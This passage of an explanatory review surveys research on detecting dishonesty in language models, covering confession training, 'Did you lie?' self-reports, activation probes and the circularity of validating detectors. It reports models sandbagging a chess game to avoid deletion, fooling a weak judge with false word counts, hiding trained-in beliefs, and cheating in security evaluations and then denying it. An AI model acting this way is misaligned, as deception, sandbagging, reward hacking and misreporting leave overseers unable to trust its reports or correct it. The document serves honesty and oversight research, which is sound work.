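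By their standard, a contradiction that MASK counts as a lie is one only if at least one of the two answers comes from a genuine belief. An honesty score might therefore be meaningful for a model's statements about capital cities but not for its statements about poverty rates. MASK can compare two answers without ground truth, but under the accuracy condition, showing that a model has beliefs requires some questions whose answers the examiner already knows.

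In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject the idea that language models lie. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks and colleagues put ChatGPT in the second group because its makers designed it to produce convincing text rather than to convey truths. They leave open whether it has intentions. If it doesn't, they argue, it is still indifferent to truth but isn't trying to mislead anyone about what it is doing.

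Levinstein and Herrmann had already questioned this kind of inference in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A system trained only to predict text may predict it better by keeping track of what is true, just as animals shaped only by survival and reproduction benefit from seeing where predators are. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does this. Later training often rewards correct answers directly, which gives a further advantage to models that track the truth.

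The behaviour of Mythos 5.1 does not fit neatly into either account. It identified a claim as false before repeating it, so some part of the process was sensitive to truth. Yet what it wrote depended on the instructions and the low risk of harm, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by not caring about the truth. Hicks and colleagues could also reply that the written reasoning is itself just text that sounds convincing.

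If language models are indifferent to the truth, a MASK score doesn't measure honesty, because an indifferent speaker neither reports its beliefs nor contradicts them. The score would still show how often a prompt can push a model away from its usual answer, which is useful to anyone who relies on that answer. On this view, a rate of 85% would measure how consistently Mythos 5.1 answers under pressure, and it would be a mistake to call the other 15% lies.

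## Can a model's own reports or internal states reveal dishonesty?

MASK compares two of a model's answers, so it can't catch a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure. To catch that, an examiner needs evidence beyond the answers. The examiner could ask the model whether it was honest, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise lies from the numbers the network computes while it writes.

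### Asking a model whether it lied

Asking a model whether it lied may reveal dishonesty even though the model could lie again, because its reason for the first lie may not apply to the follow-up question. For example, a model that misled a customer on a company's behalf has less reason to mislead an auditor. The MASK researchers relied on this when they used GPT-4o's self-reports to check their verdicts, and Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested it far more widely in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*.

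They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one, a company's spokesperson has to explain a product recall. In another, a chess program learns that it faces deletion if it plays too well, and picks a worse move. In a third, the model sees multiple-choice examples in which the starred option is always right, then gets questions with a star next to a wrong option. It picks the starred option and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

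As in MASK, a response became a candidate lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. GPT-5 was then given the correct answers and used to review the candidates, which changed about 25% of the labels. GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's on 60–100% of examples, depending on the category, but most categories had only ten examples. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

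They report results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose a detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four lie-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks answers, regardless of where the examiner sets the threshold. If the examiner flags everything above 0.5, this detector catches one of the two lies and wrongly flags one of the two honest answers, which is no better than chance.

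The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to answer "Did you lie?" correctly on half the types of lie, then tested it on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training. On the others it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without training, and further training didn't close the gap. Qwen3-235B, a model nearly nine times the size, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it without training it first.

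That last figure is impressive, but it may not show that Qwen3-235B can introspect. Some of the system prompts explicitly instructed the model to lie, so any reader of the full conversation could spot the lie. Another language model also assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so part of the score may reflect agreement between two models that are good at reading transcripts. Models of every size did better when asked whether another AI had lied, which suggests that much of the skill is in reading the transcript. Hopkins and colleagues explain this gap differently, suggesting that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when asked about itself.

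### Why the training did not carry over

One possible reason is that a model has no access to how it reached its answer. In the star experiment, the star may determine which option the model picks, while the model builds its explanation from the content of the question. If no information about the star's influence reaches the explanation, the model is inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. Training on the label "lie" would not give it access to the real reason.

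Hopkins and colleagues take their other two explanations from objections that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised. First, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, because a model with little confidence in its answer may change it in response to a user's opinion without aiming to mislead anyone. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels in the setting that tested whether models favour text presented as their own, it changed 46% of them, so a detector trained on the original labels could have learned to recognise agreement instead of lying. Second, the prompt may have changed what the model believed while it played a part, in which case the detector learned to recognise a change of context.

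The pattern of transfer is consistent with all three explanations. Training the detector on a task where models falsely denied having an ability helped it recognise deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to be less capable. Training it on factual lies did not help with role-play. Superficial resemblance between two settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lying did.

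Hopkins and colleagues trained only a small number of added parameters, for five passes through the data, and they acknowledge that other kinds of training might transfer better. They did not test deception that arose during actual use. Their results are still a reason for caution about any lie detector whose reported accuracy covers only the kinds of lie it was trained on.

### False answers that nobody staged

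Most tests of lie detectors use models that researchers have told or trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses models that Chinese developers have trained to withhold certain politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about these subjects, the models often refuse or state something false, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

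The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, 10 for development and 90 for testing. To build an answer key, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared in at least three answers, and had a second model verify them, which gave more than 1,500 facts. The answer key therefore also comes from language models, though not ones with the same restrictions.

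Changing the prompt, or training the models further on honesty examples about unrelated subjects, made them produce many more of the facts. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models produced 26% of the facts before the unrelated training and 73% after it. The training data contained none of these facts, so they must already have been stored in the model. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a few correct answers, which could be lucky guesses. No method removed the false answers completely.

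Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. When the prompt attributed an answer to another model, the censored model identified falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers treated as the upper limit. Asking a model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased worked less well. Qwen3-32B flagged its false answers but tended to flag truthful ones too. The smaller model flagged truthful answers more often than untruthful ones, so relying on its self-reports would have been worse than guessing.

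The test also left out the hardest cases, the answers on which the researchers' measures of accuracy disagreed, because people might reasonably label those either way. That left fairly clear truths and falsehoods, but a model's account of itself would be most useful for half-truths. The labels also record only whether an answer was false, not whether the model recognised the falsehood on that occasion.

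### Training a model to confess

A developer can also train a model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a request, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting that it cheated.

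The scoring doesn't require labels showing whether the model broke its instructions. It rewards detailed accounts backed by evidence, on the assumption that a true account is easier to support than an invented one. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the incentive in terms of probabilities in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a false denial would fool the judge half the time. If the judge accepts an honest admission more often than that, the model gets more reward on average by admitting what it did. An admission is easy to check because it can point to the exact place where the answer went wrong.

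One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted to nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, that share rises to 44%. Readers therefore also need the rate of misbehaviour to judge how far to trust a confession that reports none.

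OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused by the instructions or unaware of its mistake. That is reassuring, but it makes the gains from training harder to interpret. If the model rarely concealed anything deliberately, training may have made its reports more thorough without making it more honest. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly improved reports of bad behaviour that had actually occurred. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model had deliberately underperformed to avoid a consequence of scoring too well. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

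The argument from probabilities also requires that the judge have some chance of catching a false denial. If a model does something the judge can't detect, the judge will almost always accept "I followed all the instructions," and an honest admission can hardly score better. The reward then gives the model little reason to prefer the truth. Christiano and colleagues described the same difficulty with a reporter that tells people what they would conclude for themselves. Barak and colleagues raise a related limitation, that a model might honestly answer everything the confession asks about but leave out things nobody thought to ask.

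Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler kind of training, in which a model admitted its occasional factual mistakes when asked. The effect carried over to a very different situation, in which the model pursued a hidden objective and the researchers questioned it. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of findings that were correct. The score was 0.98 for the trained model and 0 for the model without this training, which lied when questioned. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective.

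The method can make a model more candid about its errors but also cause it to make more of them. In a follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe training in which the model lies in half of its first answers and then confesses. They report that after this training it makes more factual mistakes on similar questions.

### Asking models about cheating

Questions about what a model did are easier to check than questions about what it believes, because software can record its actions. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests in which models had attempted things the rules did not allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge these attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*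 (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models and that most would not admit having done anything wrong.

In some of these replies, the model acknowledged the action but described it as permitted. AISI thinks these models may have misunderstood the rules, which would make the description an honest mistake rather than a lie. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so the examiners couldn't always use it to tell a misunderstanding from a cover-up.

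These results look much worse than OpenAI's, but the two tests were very different. OpenAI trained its model to write confessions and asked for a detailed report on each instruction, while the institute questioned models that may not have had this training. Still, the comparison suggests that an examiner can't assume a released model will confess just because another model learned to.

### Reading the network's activations

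A probe bypasses the model's words. As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for statements they have labelled honest or dishonest, then fit a weight for each number. If *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*,

and a high score indicates a lie. A probe of this kind is called linear because it only adds up weighted numbers. It is cheap to run, since the network computes the activations anyway.

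What a probe learns depends on its training examples. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on 306 pairs in which the model's words were identical and only the instructions differed. In one pair, both answers state that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but one follows an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. Because the sentence is true both times, the probe can't have learned to recognise false sentences from this pair and must have picked up some trace of the instruction. Even so, the probes detected falsehoods about the censored topics, and in the smaller model they did nearly as well as asking the model to classify its own answers.

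Probes can therefore pick up a useful signal in a setting far from their training data. But that signal may reflect that the model was told to lie, and could be absent in a model that lies without instructions.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements may learn whatever its labellers believe, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Fluri and colleagues apply the same logic to a model's answers.

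For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one version that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activations for both. They then look for a probe that assigns a probability of truth to each version, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and makes this penalty as small as possible on average:

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 50% to everything, which would also make the first term zero.

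Take the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon:

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | First term | Second term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first row is correct about the Wall and the second repeats the myth, but both have the same penalty. A probe that reversed every answer would be just as consistent as one that got them all right, so someone has to decide which end of its scale means "true". One reliable example could settle that for a probe that tracks truth perfectly, but it would not show whether the probe tracks truth at all.

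Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Many properties other than truth belong to a statement but not to its negation. Being believed by most people is one example. A probe that tracked this property would agree with a truth probe on most questions, but it would label the myth about the Wall as true. They also found that existing probes could fail after a change as basic as adding "not" to a sentence.

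*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains a further weakness of Burns's method. The most obvious difference between the two versions of a question is that one contains "Yes" and the other "No". The method removes this difference and relies on the next most prominent one being about knowledge. If the texts differ in some other striking way, the probe may detect that instead.

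### Probes on lies that models have learned

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK institute tested whether detectors that catch a model lying on instruction also catch lies instilled by training. They first looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden flaws, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it or learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a detector that found no lie would be correct but scored as wrong.

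They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked for the beliefs separately. One type of model has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When it translates the user's account of a shopping trip into French, it uses feminine endings, but when the user asks, it replies that it has no information about their gender. Its written reasoning shows that it is concealing the belief. In new situations where the user's gender mattered, the models acted on the belief 60% of the time in one version and 78% in another, so the belief seems to influence more than the sentences they were trained on.

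The researchers used two probes. The first follows a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 and reads the model's activations while it answers. For the second, the researchers asked the model "Did you lie?" and read the activations at its yes or no, whichever it gave. They also used a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance.

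| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked trained-in lies above honest answers three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which was evidently wrong for these models. Without labelled lies from the model under test, an examiner could not know where to move the threshold.

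To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender in its prompt. The probe on "Did you lie?" then worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training seems to have weakened the probe's signal. The other two detectors still did poorly, which suggests they don't suit this kind of lie.

The best detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning and answer but not its activations, and scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, so they had built models whose lies this judge could catch. It would find lies much harder to detect in a model that did not write down its reasons.

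All the detectors worked better with more capable models when tested on lies told on instruction, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues think detectors could be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but conclude that current ones can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Even a detector with few false alarms is hard to use when lies are rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. At those rates, if 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were lies, the probe would catch about 73 of them and flag 999 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 15 would be a lie.

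### What else a detector might have learned

A lie detector can score well by detecting something unrelated to lying. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on numerical representations of text to catch sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The probes caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

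The research group EleutherAI ran into similar problems in a lie detection contest in July 2026. Afterward, its researchers tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets. Each also reversed on at least one other, giving honest answers higher deception scores than lies, so an examiner who didn't know about the reversal would be better off without the probe.

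Their best method without access to activations used a small language model as a judge. The judge answered the question itself, broke the suspect model's reply into factual claims, and looked for false ones. The AUROC averaged 0.926 on the contest's validation data, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945. But the judge's instructions were to call a reply deceptive if it confidently stated even one false detail. An honest mistake would meet that description, so the method is closer to a truth score than an honesty score, though it works on lies about well-known facts.

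One experiment took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the rest. Three judge models told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly was a better predictor of whether the reply was false, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can estimate which questions another model can answer from which ones it can answer itself. This would fail for a fact that only the model being judged had learned.

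### Which lies can validate a detector?

To measure how often a detector is right, a researcher needs statements already labelled as lies or honest answers. But labelling a statement as a lie requires showing what the model believed, which is what the detector was supposed to do. Cooney and colleagues describe this as a form of circularity. A test set can therefore include only lies that some other method can already identify.

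The other method usually compares answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule is sensible, but it excludes lies the model tells without being instructed to and lies it tells every time. The belief-based definition behind Liars' Bench can also be too broad. In one example that EleutherAI quotes, a model announces that it will give a deceptive answer and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The answer contradicts the model's belief, but the announcement makes it unlikely to deceive the reader.

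Testing a lie detector only on lies that other methods can confirm can inflate its score. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and other methods can confirm 60 of them. The detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 4 of the remaining 40, because it relies on some of the same clues as the other methods. Its measured detection rate would be 90%, but it actually catches 58% of the lies. Adding more confirmed lies to the test would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 58%.

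Testing a detector on types of lie it wasn't trained on, as Hopkins and colleagues did, exposes some of this weakness. Casademunt and colleagues' censored models also help because the researchers didn't create the falsehoods. Yet they could study these falsehoods only because the models sometimes told the truth and people elsewhere had recorded the facts. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that good lie detectors may remove the need for ground truth when training models to be honest, but checking the detectors would still require it.

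Cooney and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team trains models to lie and evade detectors while another team tries to catch them. The first team would know which statements it had trained the model to make but would still have to show that the model believed the opposite. If the model's reasoning, other answers and actions all fitted the false statement, the first team could not tell whether the model was concealing a lie perfectly or training had changed what it believed.
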